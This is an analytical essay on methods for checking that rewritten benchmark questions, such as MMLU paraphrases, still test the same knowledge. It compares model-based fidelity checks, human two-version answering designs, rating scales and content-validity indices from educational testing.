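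Paraphrasing lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by an average of 6.6 points on the full question sets for four MMLU subjects, but by only 0.7 points on the "mastered" questions. Li and colleagues don't give the number of mastered questions, but the decimals in their results fit sets of 87 in world history, 110 in professional psychology and 41 in professional medicine. If those sizes are right, GPT-4 Turbo's total of correct answers fell by one in history and in medicine and rose by one in psychology. Its total in college mathematics did not change.

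A memorized question would pass this test too. All the models may get a question right because they all learned the subject, or because they all trained on the question itself. MMLU has been public since 2020, so the second explanation is a real possibility, and selecting questions that every model gets right does not rule it out. Suppose the boiling water question is in this set because all the models have stored its answer, and a paraphrase omits the pressure. If the paraphrase still triggers GPT-4 Turbo's stored answer, the model gives 90 °C both times, and the faulty paraphrase passes.

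This only works if the model's memory of a question carries over to new wording, which it often does. When Opoku and Banahene leaked arithmetic questions to four models, the models kept most of their advantage on paraphrases they had never seen. If the memory did not carry over, the test would make the opposite error of rejecting a good paraphrase because GPT-4 Turbo failed it.

Li and colleagues' own results include a similar false alarm. When they moved the options in front of the question, which cannot change what the question requires, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the mastered history questions fell by 11.5 points, or ten questions out of 87. By the logic of the test, moving the options is not knowledge-preserving. Li and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the model's sensitivity to order. They are surely right, but they could reject the test's result only because they already knew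 that the content was the same. With a paraphrase, the test is meant to find out whether the content is the same.

The mastered questions are also a small and unusually easy part of the benchmark. If the set sizes are right, they make up 37% of the history questions, 18% of psychology and 15% of medicine. The test leaves out the long case descriptions that at least one model gets wrong, which are probably where a rewriter is most likely to lose a detail.

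### Starting with models that have not seen the test

The most careful model-only check comes from Sun and colleagues, who looked for uncontaminated models rather than for questions that a possibly contaminated model has mastered. They applied three detection methods to 14 open models. The first was the test with the hidden wrong option. The second checked whether a model gave unusually high probability to even the least likely words in a text, and the third checked whether it gave higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their listed order. They excluded every model that showed signs of contamination under any method on any benchmark, which left ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

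They then contaminated these ten models on purpose. In the mild version, they mixed the benchmark with 20,000 ordinary training examples, as might happen by accident. In the intensive version, they trained the model only on the benchmark, going through it three times, as a cheating developer might. This gave them versions of each model from before and after it saw the test, which are almost never both available for a commercial model.

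Write M for the clean model and M⁺ for the contaminated one, D for the original benchmark and D′ for the updated one. R(M, D) is the list of M's results on D, with a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one. H is the share of positions at which two such lists differ. Sun and colleagues' two requirements for an updated benchmark then become:

fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D′))

contamination resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D′), R(M⁺, D′))

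Comparing results question by question shows differences that overall accuracy misses. Suppose a benchmark has five questions, and a clean model gets questions 1 and 2 right on the original version and questions 4 and 5 right on the updated one. Its accuracy is 40% both times, but the results match only on question 3, so the fidelity is 0.2 and the updated test apparently measures something different.

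For MMLU, Sun and colleagues used 1,000 questions, 50 from each of 20 subjects. Averaged over the ten models, some of their 20 kinds of update scored as follows:

| Change to the MMLU questions | Fidelity | Resistance (mild) | Resistance (intensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Irrelevant text added | 0.948 | 0.885 | 0.860 |
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
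| Options reordered | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Context added, question and options reworded | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| The same, with extra wrong options and a new order | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question on basic facts and ideas | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Replacing words with synonyms changed the result on about 65 questions in 1,000 and gave almost no protection against contamination. The heaviest update meant to preserve meaning (second-to-last row) changed the result on 314. Only questions with a different meaning resisted contamination much better, and they had some of the lowest fidelity.

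A model that guessed blindly among four options in both versions would have an average fidelity of 0.625, because its results match whenever both guesses are right (1 time in 16) or both are wrong (9 times in 16). A fidelity in the 0.6s is therefore close to what guessing would produce, and a score of 0.686 does not mean that 69% of the questions came through intact.

For checking rewrites, fidelity has a big advantage over the test Xu and colleagues ran because it uses a clean model, which has not seen the original question and so cannot fill in a missing condition from memory. The model can still infer the condition from the answer options or make the same assumption as the rewriter.

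It is also hard to be sure that a model is uncontaminated. Sun and colleagues treated Vicuna-7B v1.5 as uncontaminated and included it among their ten models. Xu and colleagues chose the same model because it was reported to be contaminated with MMLU, and they got it to reproduce the exact options of 909 MMLU questions. The two results may be compatible. Sun and colleagues' methods give one score for a whole benchmark, so a model that has memorized one question in fifteen could pass. If the rewrite of a memorized question is faulty, such a model could still answer it correctly from memory.

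### What a mismatch means

Fidelity measures how often a model's result changes, but not why. Reordering the options alone changed the result on 186 MMLU questions in 1,000, though it doesn't change what the questions require. In the table's two rows with reworded questions, adding wrong options and changing their order lowered fidelity from 0.836 to 0.686, so close to half of the mismatches for the heaviest update seem to come from the options rather than the new wording.

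A large fall in accuracy is just as hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that Baichuan2-7B's accuracy on the college-level Chinese exam questions dropped from 52.2% to 30.7% when GPT-4 reworded them, but only to 46.8% when the options were shuffled. The model may have depended on the familiar wording, or GPT-4 may have left out things the model needed, and the scores would be the same in either case.

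Sun and colleagues accept that low fidelity calls for manual checks, and that an update which needs them is no longer fully automatic. Two of their examples show why the checks are needed. One original question asks for the products of the reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. The update asks how the products of this reaction compare with those of other reactions between acids and bases, which is much harder. Another original question asks, "At what age can you vote?" The update adds background about democracy and places the question in the United States, which makes the original answer wrong.

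A model might answer either question correctly before the rewrite and incorrectly after it, and the two changes would look identical in the data. But the chemistry question has to be dropped because it has become a different question, while the voting question can be repaired by deleting a few words. A person who reads the original and rewritten versions side by side can see this in under a minute.

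## Having people answer both versions

People can take the two-version test too. Someone who has never seen the boiling water question cannot fill a gap in the rewrite from memory, as a contaminated model can. If the rewrite leaves out the air pressure, the omission will probably show up as a change of answer, from 100 °C on the rewrite to 90 °C on the original, which gives the pressure as 0.7 atmospheres.

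The argument assumes that the annotators haven't memorized the benchmark. That is a safe assumption for most people, and specialists are the most likely exceptions. Hendrycks and colleagues took some of MMLU's questions from practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the licensing exam in professional psychology, so a psychologist who studied the same material may recognize a few.

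People who don't remember the original question can still answer a faulty rewrite correctly, as models can, by working backwards from the options or by sharing an assumption with the rewriter.

### Four possible results

A person who answers both versions of a question can be right in both, in one or in neither.

| Result | What it suggests about the rewrite | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
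| Right in both | It kept what this person needed | A lucky guess repeated, or a gap filled from the options |
| Right only in the original | It lost information or now requires different knowledge | A slip, an unfamiliar format, or more time to think |
| Right only in the rewrite | It contains an added hint | A slip, a lucky guess, or a badly worded original |
| Wrong in both | Very little | The person doesn't know the subject, or the answer key is wrong |

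When the same person answers both versions, they bring the same knowledge of chemistry or law to each, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why one answer is right and the other wrong. The difference can still come from luck or from remembering the version they saw first.

### TrinEval's human test

Xu and colleagues took one question from each of 56 MMLU subjects for each of two rewriters, Qwen and GPT-4o, for a total of 112 items. They call this number a temporary compromise due to lack of time. For each item, three annotators independently answered the rewrite, then the original, and then rated how well the rewrite had preserved the required knowledge.

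| | Qwen's rewrites | GPT-4o's rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both versions | 96.296% | 96.667% |
| Right only in the original | 3.704% | 3.333% |
| Right only in the rewrite | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The percentages in each column add up to 100 without a row for questions that people got wrong in both versions. Xu and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of the "correctly answered" questions, but don't say how many there were.

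The three decimal places in the percentages narrow down the number of correctly answered questions they are based on. In lowest terms, 96.296% is 26/27 and 3.704% is 1/27, while 96.667% is 29/30 and 3.333% is 1/30. The base should therefore be a multiple of 27 for Qwen and a multiple of 30 for GPT-4o. Each rewriter had only 56 items, so if the percentages are of items, the base must be 30 for GPT-4o and either 27 or 54 for Qwen. For Qwen, 27 is more plausible because it is closer to GPT-4o's 30, and the same people answered questions from the same subjects.

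On this reading, people got at least one version right for 27 of the 56 Qwen items and 30 of the 56 GPT-4o items. The other 55 items, which they got wrong in both versions, provided almost no information about the rewrites. The 3.704% and the 3.333% would each represent a single question.

This is only one possible inference, because Xu and colleagues don't explain how they combined the three annotators' answers. They may have averaged three separate percentages, or they may have pooled the answers, which would give 168 pairs of answers for each rewriter. If they pooled them, counts of 81 and 90 would fit, again about half, but so would 162 and 150, which would mean that the annotators got nearly everything right. Publishing the counts would settle the matter.

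### What answering the rewrite first can hide

Xu and colleagues had good reason to put the rewrite first, because annotators then had only the rewrite to go on. An annotator who had just read "0.7 atmospheres" in the original would remember it and might not notice that the rewrite left it out.

The same order makes added hints very hard to detect. Suppose an annotator doesn't know which planet has the shortest year, but the rewrite's hint about the planet closest to the Sun leads them to Mercury. They then see the original, which has no hint, and choose Mercury again because they have just learned the answer. They are recorded as right on both versions, even though they needed the hint.

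An annotator would be right only on the rewrite if they answered it correctly and then changed to a wrong answer on seeing the original. That could happen through a slip, or because the original is confusing, but it should be rare whether or not the rewrites contain hints. This procedure would therefore produce counts close to the two zeros in the table even if the rewrites did contain hints.

This matters most for Qwen, which had done better on its own rewrites than on the originals. The annotators got no question right only in the rewrite, but this does nothing to rule out hints as the reason for Qwen's better results, because the annotators could carry an answer over from one version to the other. The models could not, since they answered each version in a separate prompt. The sample is also small. At Qwen's rate of 6.7%, even annotators with no memory of the first version would have been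 right only in the rewrite on about two of 27 questions.

The results in the second row are also hard to interpret, because annotators answer the original after the rewrite and some will work out the answer on the second attempt. A question that someone gets right only in the original may therefore have a good rewrite. Xu and colleagues had only one or two such questions per rewriter, so describing each one would have been more informative than giving a percentage.

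Xu and colleagues also don't specify whether, among the 112 items, the 56 questions rewritten by Qwen were the same as the 56 rewritten by GPT-4o. If they were, and the same annotators worked through both sets, they would already have read each original before seeing the second rewriter's version. Putting the rewrite first would then have given no protection for that half of the items.

### Better orders and separate groups

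It would help to have half of the annotators answer the original first and the other half answer the rewrite first. If someone fails the original question about planets and then answers the rewrite correctly, the rewrite probably contains a hint. But this order hides lost information, because an annotator who has read the original remembers the pressure even if the rewrite omits it. Researchers would have to report the two groups separately, since the original-first group would miss most lost information, the rewrite-first group would miss most hints, and pooling the results would dilute the evidence for both faults.

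A cleaner solution is to show each person only one version of a question. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 computer science students had to work out what short programs would output. Each program had five versions, some deliberately hard to read. Each student saw only one version of any program, and the researchers balanced the assignment so that every version appeared about equally often.

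Researchers can divide the questions into sets A and B. One group of people answers the rewrites of A and the originals of B, and the other group answers the originals of A and the rewrites of B. Everyone answers both rewrites and originals, but nobody sees both versions of the same question, so nobody can carry an answer over. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a larger design of this kind, in which people both solved problems and graded solutions. The researchers divided 60 problems into four sets, and each participant's four tasks drew on different sets. Half of the participants solved problems first and half graded first, so that tiredness and practice would affect both kinds of task equally.

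Using separate groups for the two versions takes many more people, because each person answers only one version and can't be compared with themselves. Suppose ten people answer the original question and ten others answer its rewrite, and eight of the first group and four of the second get it right. If the versions were equally hard, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in six, so it is weak evidence of a fault in the rewrite. TrinEval's three annotators would be far too few. Separate groups work better for estimating how much harder or easier a whole set of rewrites is than for finding the individual bad ones.

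Researchers with few annotators could have the same people answer the other version a few weeks later. It is uncertain how much they would forget by then, especially in TrinEval, where both versions have the same four options. Someone who puzzled over a question may recognize the options long after forgetting its wording, or may have looked up the answer in the meantime.

None of these changes shows whether people needed the rewrite to answer correctly. To check, another group could see only the four options. If most of them still choose the right answer, other people's success with the rewrite is weak evidence that it kept the necessary information. The same comparison is useful with models, but people may be better or worse than a particular model at spotting the option that looks right, so it is worth running with people like those who will answer the rewrites.

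### Who knows enough to be useful?

Someone who doesn't know the subject will usually get both versions wrong. This is a serious limitation for a benchmark as broad as MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues found that unspecialized workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, got 34.5% of the questions right. That is not far above chance and far below the roughly 89.8% estimated for experts.

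The difference is even larger after allowing for luck. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Then:

share right = k + (1 − k) / 4

For the Mechanical Turk workers, an accuracy of 0.345 gives a k of about 0.13. Out of 100 questions, they knew about 13 and guessed another 22 correctly. For the experts, k is about 0.86, with three or four correct guesses per 100. The model is crude, because people can often rule out an option or two, but it gives an idea of how much each kind of annotator can contribute. If a rewrite drops a necessary condition, an unspecialized worker has about a 13% chance of knowing enough for the omission to affect their answer.

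Lucky guesses also distort the results somewhat. Someone who guesses C on the rewrite will probably choose C again on the original a minute later. If C is the right answer, the person gets both versions right without understanding either.

Xu and colleagues don't describe their annotators' education or subject knowledge. If the annotators did get about half of the items right, they scored between Hendrycks and colleagues' crowd workers and the experts, roughly as one might expect of educated people answering mostly outside their own fields. By the formula above, a single person with those scores would have known the answers to about 17 of the 56 Qwen items and 21 of the 56 GPT-4o items. This is only a rough guide for three people whose answers were combined in an unknown way. Choosing one question from every subject made the sample broad, but it also ensured that each annotator would face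 many questions on subjects they didn't know well.

It would be better to have lawyers answer the law questions and chemists answer the chemistry questions. Researchers with only a few specialists could test fewer subjects and limit their conclusions to those. They would also have to verify the specialists' expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to decide whether "they" referred to one person or to several. Crowd workers who had declared expertise in the English language got 68.5% right, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. Local student annotators got 80.8%. The recruitment platform's description of "English language" expertise probably didn't make clear that the researchers wanted knowledge of linguistics.

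*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI systems, recruited biologists with a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience. It also required at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and two years of programming in Python, and checked résumés. It paid $200 for each completed task, which could take up to five hours. An MMLU question takes minutes, so checking rewrites should cost far less per item, but it would need experts in many more fields.

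Knowledgeable annotators, like knowledgeable models, may correct a faulty question without noticing. An experienced programming teacher, for example, may read the activation record question as if the missing "NOT" were still there. Annotators should therefore be told to answer the question as written, and be given an extra option such as "cannot be determined from the question". Without that option, a careful expert who notices the fault still has to choose one of the four answers, and may well choose the one in the key.

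Some tests require no expertise. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026) is about puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, whose organizers design them to require no knowledge of linguistics or of any particular language. In a "Rosetta Stone" puzzle, solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from sentences and their translations. The researchers turned such puzzles into "Match-Up" puzzles, where solvers have to pair the sentences with their translations, and found no drop in people's performance. Because the puzzles need no prior knowledge, a wrong answer is less likely to reflect an annotator's lack of expertise. But equal scores don't establish that both versions require the same reasoning. In a Match-Up puzzle, for instance, solvers can pair sentences by elimination, which could offset added difficulty elsewhere.

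### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Using people doesn't help if they paste the questions into a chatbot. An annotator who doesn't know the answer to the damaged boiling water question might ask ChatGPT, get a memorized 90 °C, and enter that as their own answer. They may do the same with the original. Both answers would then be correct, and the faulty rewrite would pass because the model had memorized the answer.

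Estimates of how often online participants use AI to complete studies vary widely. The best evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their records on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants. 68% of them had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 5% of them accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions.

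That 1% covers all kinds of studies, including many opinion surveys, where a chatbot saves little effort. People have more reason to use one on a hard exam question. About half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning, and about half involved fixed formats such as multiple choice. The count also excludes other chatbots, which most of the participants also used. But the sample included only regular ChatGPT users, so the rate for Prolific as a whole could be lower.

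Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, used keystroke records to look for answers that participants could not have typed themselves. About 9% of 928 people on Prolific gave such answers, despite measures to deter cheating. These people outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so in a two-version test they would look like the best annotators.

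The choice of platform can matter more than anything else. In a summer 2025 survey on privacy and drones, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk as likely chatbot users, based on copying and pasting and on what people admitted. Hendrycks and colleagues measured their 34.5% accuracy on Mechanical Turk in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. If the test were repeated there today, the score might reflect the chatbots' knowledge more than the workers'.

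Comparing people's answers to the two versions might also measure random clicking. The people whom Xu and Malkin flagged did worse than the others on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67.4% correct against 90.9%), although every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that some participants used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without much attention. Nearly all of the flagged people were on Mechanical Turk, so the difference may have more to do with the platform than with chatbots.

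Asking people not to use AI seems to help somewhat. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged four of 50 people without such a request and none of 50 with it, a difference that could be chance. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, had 720 people summarize scientific abstracts, a task that chatbots do easily. A direct request combined with showing the text as an image reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Chatbots can now read screenshots, so an image is little obstacle. Blocking copy and paste has side effects. When Xu and Malkin did it on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

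Language model use is harder to detect in multiple-choice answers because they have no writing style to judge. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about free-text studies. Of the 100 who had run them, 44 had noticed responses written by language models, most often because of the writing style or an unusually fast completion time. Completion time is also unreliable, since the people Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six. Prolific's detector screens only open-ended answers. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 from studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

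Average rates of chatbot use are little reassurance when there are only a few annotators, because if one of three uses a chatbot, a third of the answers are suspect. But a small group is easy to supervise. The students in the code experiment worked in one room for 75 minutes, with three researchers present and with search engines and language models banned. For *ABC-Bench*, the researchers monitored remote experts by taking screenshots of their screens through the hiring platform and comparing their submissions with answers from AI models.

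Xu and colleagues don't report whether TrinEval's annotators could use the internet or how long they had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, treats these two details as the minimum for any human comparison. The annotators' low accuracy is some reassurance that they didn't rely on a chatbot. GPT-4o got 91% of the original questions right in its own set, so people who had relied on a chatbot would probably have done much better than half, if half is the right reading of the annotators' percentages.

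### Guess, read, answer again

A procedure with more stages can separate what annotators already knew from what they learned from the text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OKBench*, developed one for a different purpose. (They are not the team behind PertEval.) Their system produces new multiple-choice questions from each day's news, and they wanted to check that the answer keys were correct. Four doctoral students in computer science each worked through 25 questions, based on five news articles:

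1. They answered from prior knowledge alone, without seeing the article.
2. They read the article and answered the same questions again.
3. They saw the official answer and judged whether the article supported it exactly.

The instructions told the students to finish each article before moving on, because they could not change earlier answers. The form also had an "I do not know" option, which is probably why only 10 of the 100 initial guesses were right, when blind guessing would have produced about 25. After reading the article, the students chose the official answer all 100 times.

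The first stage makes the second much easier to interpret. If the students had got 90 questions right before reading anything, their perfect score afterwards would have shown little about the articles. TrinEval's test had no such stage, so when people got both versions of a question right, nobody can tell whether they could have done so from the options alone.

The article also solves much of the expertise problem, since it contained the facts about Sudanese politics that the students needed. A check of rewrites could likewise give annotators a page of reference material, such as a table of boiling points at different pressures for the boiling water question. Anyone who can read a table would find 90 °C for the original, but they wouldn't know which row to use if the rewrite had left out the pressure.

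Giving people reference material would not help find added hints. With a table of the planets' distances and years, people can easily tell which planet has the shortest year, whether or not the question mentions the Sun. Hints have to be tested on people who don't know the step the hint supplies, and those people must answer the original before they see the rewrite.

In OKBench's last stage, the students endorsed the official answer in 88 of the 100 cases, and all 12 objections came from one person. After reading the articles, that student had chosen the official answer to all 25 questions, but then declined to confirm 12 of those answers with the same text available. The student later explained that they had been unsure about the date of a news passage and had overthought the judgement. Li and colleagues blame the design of the questionnaire rather than the answers.

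## Asking people whether the rewrite requires the same knowledge

After answering both versions of a question, TrinEval's annotators rated how well the rewrite had preserved the required knowledge. A *preservation rating* is an annotator's score or yes/no verdict on whether a rewrite is knowledge-preserving. It can reveal faults that don't show up in the annotators' answers. Someone who doesn't know enough physics to answer the boiling water question can still compare the two versions and notice that "0.7 atmospheres" is missing from the rewrite. A rating can also record what is wrong with a rewrite, which a changed answer doesn't show.

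A rating is an opinion about what other people would need to know, whereas an answer shows what one person could do with the rewrite. Experts can be bad at judging what others need. For example, an astronomer may not notice that a rewrite gives a hint when it says that the planet with the shortest year is the one closest to the Sun, because the connection is so obvious to them.

### Same meaning, different knowledge

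Asking people whether two versions require the same knowledge is different from asking whether they mean the same, though the second question would be simpler. If the list from 25 to 100 becomes a list from 31 to 90, the meaning and the answer both change, but the test-taker still has to know how to count an inclusive range. When the currency question refers to Japan as an Olympic host, the country and the answer stay the same, but the test-taker also has to know that Japan hosted the Olympics.

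The two faulty updates from Sun and colleagues stay on the same topic as the original questions but test something else. One added "in the United States" to a question about the voting age from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether models answer truthfully. Sun and colleagues had classed this rewriting method as preserving meaning, and a hurried reader might agree, since both versions are about the voting age.

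The original names no country, so a truthful answer presumably has to be that the age depends on the country. A test-taker must know this and must not assume an American setting. The update requires knowing only the American age. Changing the answer key to 18 would make the update correct, but it would still not test what the original tested.

The other update turned a question about the products of hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide into a comparison with other reactions between acids and bases. Sun and colleagues consider it much harder, but in one respect it is easier. It calls the reaction a "neutralization reaction", while the original gives only the formulas. Someone who has memorized that an acid and a base give a salt and water could answer it without working out which salt. Raters might reasonably disagree about whether the update is harder, but they would have little trouble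 saying that it requires different knowledge.

### How the rating scales are worded

Xu and colleagues told TrinEval's annotators to consider two things, whether the rewrite was sufficient for a correct answer and whether it was free of redundant content. Both went into one score:

| Score | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 5 | Optimal |
| 4 | A phrase is in the wrong part of the triplet, but this doesn't affect solving the question |
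| 3 | The rewrite takes some time to understand, but the question is still solvable |
| 2 | Major information is missing, or unnecessary information has come in, but part is acceptable |
| 1 | Unsatisfactory |

The steps on this scale measure different things. A 5 differs from a 4 in tidiness, and a 4 differs from a 3 in readability. Knowledge first affects the score at 2. A 2 could mean either that the rewrite omits the pressure, which ruins the question, or that it keeps some useless words, which hardly matters.

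The scale also has no clear score for an added hint, because a hint can be short, relevant and true. If a rewrite of the medical question keeps only the three findings that point to the diagnosis, it is sufficient and contains nothing redundant. By the scale's wording it should get a 5, although it is easier than the original question.

For PertEval, Li and colleagues gave their raters four standards. The rewrite must keep the same information as the original question, including the names of things, the logic of the statements and the meaning of any equations. A human test-taker must be able to reach an answer by the same reasoning, and that answer must be equivalent to the original one. The rewrite must also state the context, conditions and goal clearly.

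The standard about reasoning comes closest to the knowledge requirement and is the only one of the four that clearly rules out the hint about the planet closest to the Sun. The rule about names blocks the switch from Japan to an Olympic host, but it is stricter than necessary, since changing apples to pears in a sum doesn't change the arithmetic required. Li and colleagues also used a single score, on which 5 is perfect and 4.0 is the borderline, so a reader can't tell which standards a rewrite that scored 3 failed.

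*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* uses a much simpler scale for the rewritten programming problems in its benchmark, P2NPCBench. Three undergraduates who compete in programming contests each read the original, then the rewrite. A rewrite gets 0 if it requires something different for even one input, or if it is ambiguous, incomplete or wrong. It gets 1 if it requires exactly the same thing in similar words, and 2 if it requires the same thing in very different words. The instructions list typical reasons for a 0, such as a changed numeric limit or a changed rule for breaking ties. Annotators who were unsure had to give a 0.

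They also had to judge each rewrite "without solving the problem". This works because a programming problem specifies an output for every input. If two statements specify the same outputs, they set the same task, and a careful reader can check that without knowing how to write the program, so the rating depends much less on expertise. But a rewrite can set the same task and be far easier or harder. This benchmark's rewrites were meant to be harder. A model kept rewriting each problem until other models failed it, and accuracy fell by 19.5 points on one class of problems and 29.6 on the other. If the same scale were used for MMLU rewrites, a rewrite that adds the planet hint would pass, because the hint leaves the question and its answer unchanged.

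The table applies the three schemes to the faulty rewrites above. The verdicts are interpretations of the printed wording, not scores from annotators.

| Rewrite | TrinEval's scale | PertEval's standards | 0/1/2 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water, pressure missing | 1 or 2 | Fails on information, answer and clarity | 0 |
| Shortest year, with the hint about the Sun | 5, or 2 if the rater calls the hint unnecessary | Fails on reasoning | 1 |
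| Japan described as an Olympic host | Probably 5 | Fails on information and reasoning | 1 |
| Voting age, United States added | 2 | Fails on information and answer | 0 |
| Neutralisation turned into a comparison | 1 or 2 | Fails on information, reasoning and answer | 0 |

A better form for questions like MMLU's would ask annotators separate yes-or-no questions. Does the rewrite keep everything that affects the answer? Does it state anything that the test-taker previously had to know or work out? Does it require a fact that the original didn't? Is the answer in the key still right, and is it the only right one? Answering these would take little longer than choosing a number from 1 to 5, and researchers could see what to repair.

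### What a mean of 4.1 can hide

The average rating was 4.101 for Qwen's rewrites and 4.369 for GPT-4o's. Because both averages are above 4.0, Xu and colleagues conclude that the rewriting affects readability somewhat but doesn't affect whether people can solve the questions. That would follow if every rewrite had scored around 4, but an average above 4 can include some much lower scores.

Suppose that 20% of Qwen's ratings were 2, the score for missing major information, and that the rest averaged 4.63:

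0.20 × 2 + 0.80 × 4.63 ≈ 4.10

One rating in five would then indicate a serious fault, with the same average. The share of 2s, p, would be largest if every other rating were a 5. The average would then be 5 − 3p, so p could be as high as 30% for Qwen and 21% for GPT-4o. It could also be zero. The averages alone can't narrow these ranges, but a count of the ratings at 2 or below would give the actual share of serious faults.

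The averages fit 168 ratings, which is what three annotators rating 56 rewrites would give (689/168 is 4.101 and 734/168 is 4.369). The annotators therefore seem to have rated every rewrite, including those of questions they couldn't answer. If they got about half of the questions wrong in both versions, as the percentages from the answering test suggest, then about half of the ratings came from people who didn't know the answer. They could still notice a missing number, but it would be harder for them to tell whether a missing sentence mattered. Xu and colleagues don't say whether the annotators saw the answer key before rating.

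Averaging can also hide a fault in a single rewrite. If one annotator correctly gives a rewrite a 2 because of the missing pressure, and the other two overlook it and each give a 5, the average is 4. On TrinEval's scale, a 4 means that a phrase is in the wrong part of the triplet, but this rewrite is useless.

Xu and colleagues preferred a graded scale to a yes-or-no question because annotators may disagree about where yes ends and no begins. That is a fair concern, but annotators can also disagree about what counts as a 2 or a 3, and whoever builds the benchmark still has to keep or discard each rewrite.

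The programming benchmark shows that an average score would reveal little about failures, even when they are few and well defined. Of 480 sampled rewrites, 20 got a 0 by majority vote, 147 got a 1 and 313 got a 2, for an average of 1.61. If the 20 failures had each got a 2, the average would have been 1.69. Publishing the counts and removing the 20 failures, as the researchers did, is much more useful than reporting an average.

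### Borrowing from educational testing

Exam writers have long faced a similar problem, because they have to show that each question tests what the syllabus says it should. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond review the standard methods in *Validity evidence based on test content* (2014). They use *content validity* to mean the degree to which a test's content fits its purpose. They quote the psychologist Samuel Messick's remark that tests fail by leaving out something that belongs, by including something that doesn't, or both. A rewritten question can fail in the same two ways, by losing information or adding hints.

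In a *rating task*, experts see a question next to its intended objective and rate how well the question measures it, for instance from 1 to 6. In a *matching task*, experts read the question without seeing the objective and choose the topic and type of thinking they believe it tests. The researchers then compare these choices with the intended ones. Matching doesn't show how well a question measures its objective, but it keeps the intended objective from influencing the experts' choices.

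TrinEval, PertEval and the programming benchmark all used rating tasks, in which the annotators knew that the rewrite was supposed to match the original. A matching task would be easy to adapt. One group of chemists could read only the original question about hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide and write down what a student needs to answer it. Another group could do the same for the update. Both groups would choose acids and bases as the topic, but the first would probably describe the thinking as recall or simple application, and the second would describe it as analysis, which is one of the levels on Sireci and Faulkner-Bond's sample form.

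A method from the 1970s, the *index of item-objective congruence*, also checks whether a question tests things it shouldn't. Judges rate the question against several objectives, giving +1 if it clearly tests an objective, −1 if it clearly doesn't, and 0 if they are unsure. With N objectives, the index for the intended one is:

index = N / (2N − 2) × (average rating on the intended objective − average rating on all objectives)

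For example, the three candidate facts could be Japan's currency, the host of the 1998 Winter Olympics, and South Korea's currency. For "What is the currency of Japan?", unanimous judges would give +1, −1 and −1. The overall average is −1/3, and the index is 3/4 × (1 + 1/3) = 1, the maximum. For the version that mentions the Olympics, they would give +1, +1 and −1, which raises the average to 1/3 and lowers the index to 3/4 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.5. If the judges had only rated how well each version tests knowledge of Japan's currency, both might have received the highest rating.

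*Indexes of Item-Objective Congruence for Multidimensional Items* (Carlson and Turner, 2003) notes that the index suits only questions that test one skill or a specified combination of skills. Many exam questions test several skills. To find the planet with the shortest year, for example, a test-taker has to know both the order of the planets and how a planet's distance from the Sun affects the length of its year. Researchers would have to specify that pair as a combination, or skip the index and publish the ratings for each fact. The separate ratings would be more informative, because they would show that the hint about the Sun had removed the need to know one of the facts.

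Nurse researchers often use a simpler measure, the content validity index. For a single item, it is the share of experts who consider it relevant. For preservation ratings, it would be the share of annotators who approve a rewrite. *The content validity index* (2006) warns that researchers have computed the figure for a whole set of items in two ways, usually without saying which. Some average the shares for the individual items, and others report the share of items that every expert approves. Suppose five annotators check ten rewrites, and five of the rewrites each draw one objection. The first method gives 0.90 and the second gives 0.50. If the objector alone noticed the missing pressure each time, 0.50 is the better summary.

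According to *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007), one advantage of the content validity index (CVI) is that it measures agreement that an item is relevant, rather than agreement of any kind. If five annotators all reject a rewrite, they agree perfectly, but the rewrite correctly scores 0. The index does not adjust for approval by chance, but the same paper offers a version that does.

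Sireci and Faulkner-Bond recommend at least ten experts who know the subject thoroughly and have been trained in the task. They also cite a rule of thumb that seven out of ten should agree that a question matches its objective. The three rewriting studies had three or four scores for each rewrite. With three annotators, all three must approve to meet a 70% threshold, since two out of three is only 67%.

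Beck, in a critique of expert judgements in test development, objects that when experts contradict each other, there is almost never a criterion for deciding who is right. This is less of a problem for rewrites than for new exam questions, because annotators can compare the rewrite with the original. Someone who claims that a condition is missing can point to it in the original. Experts may still disagree about whether the condition matters or whether a phrase gives something away, and the natural way to find out is to have people answer the question.

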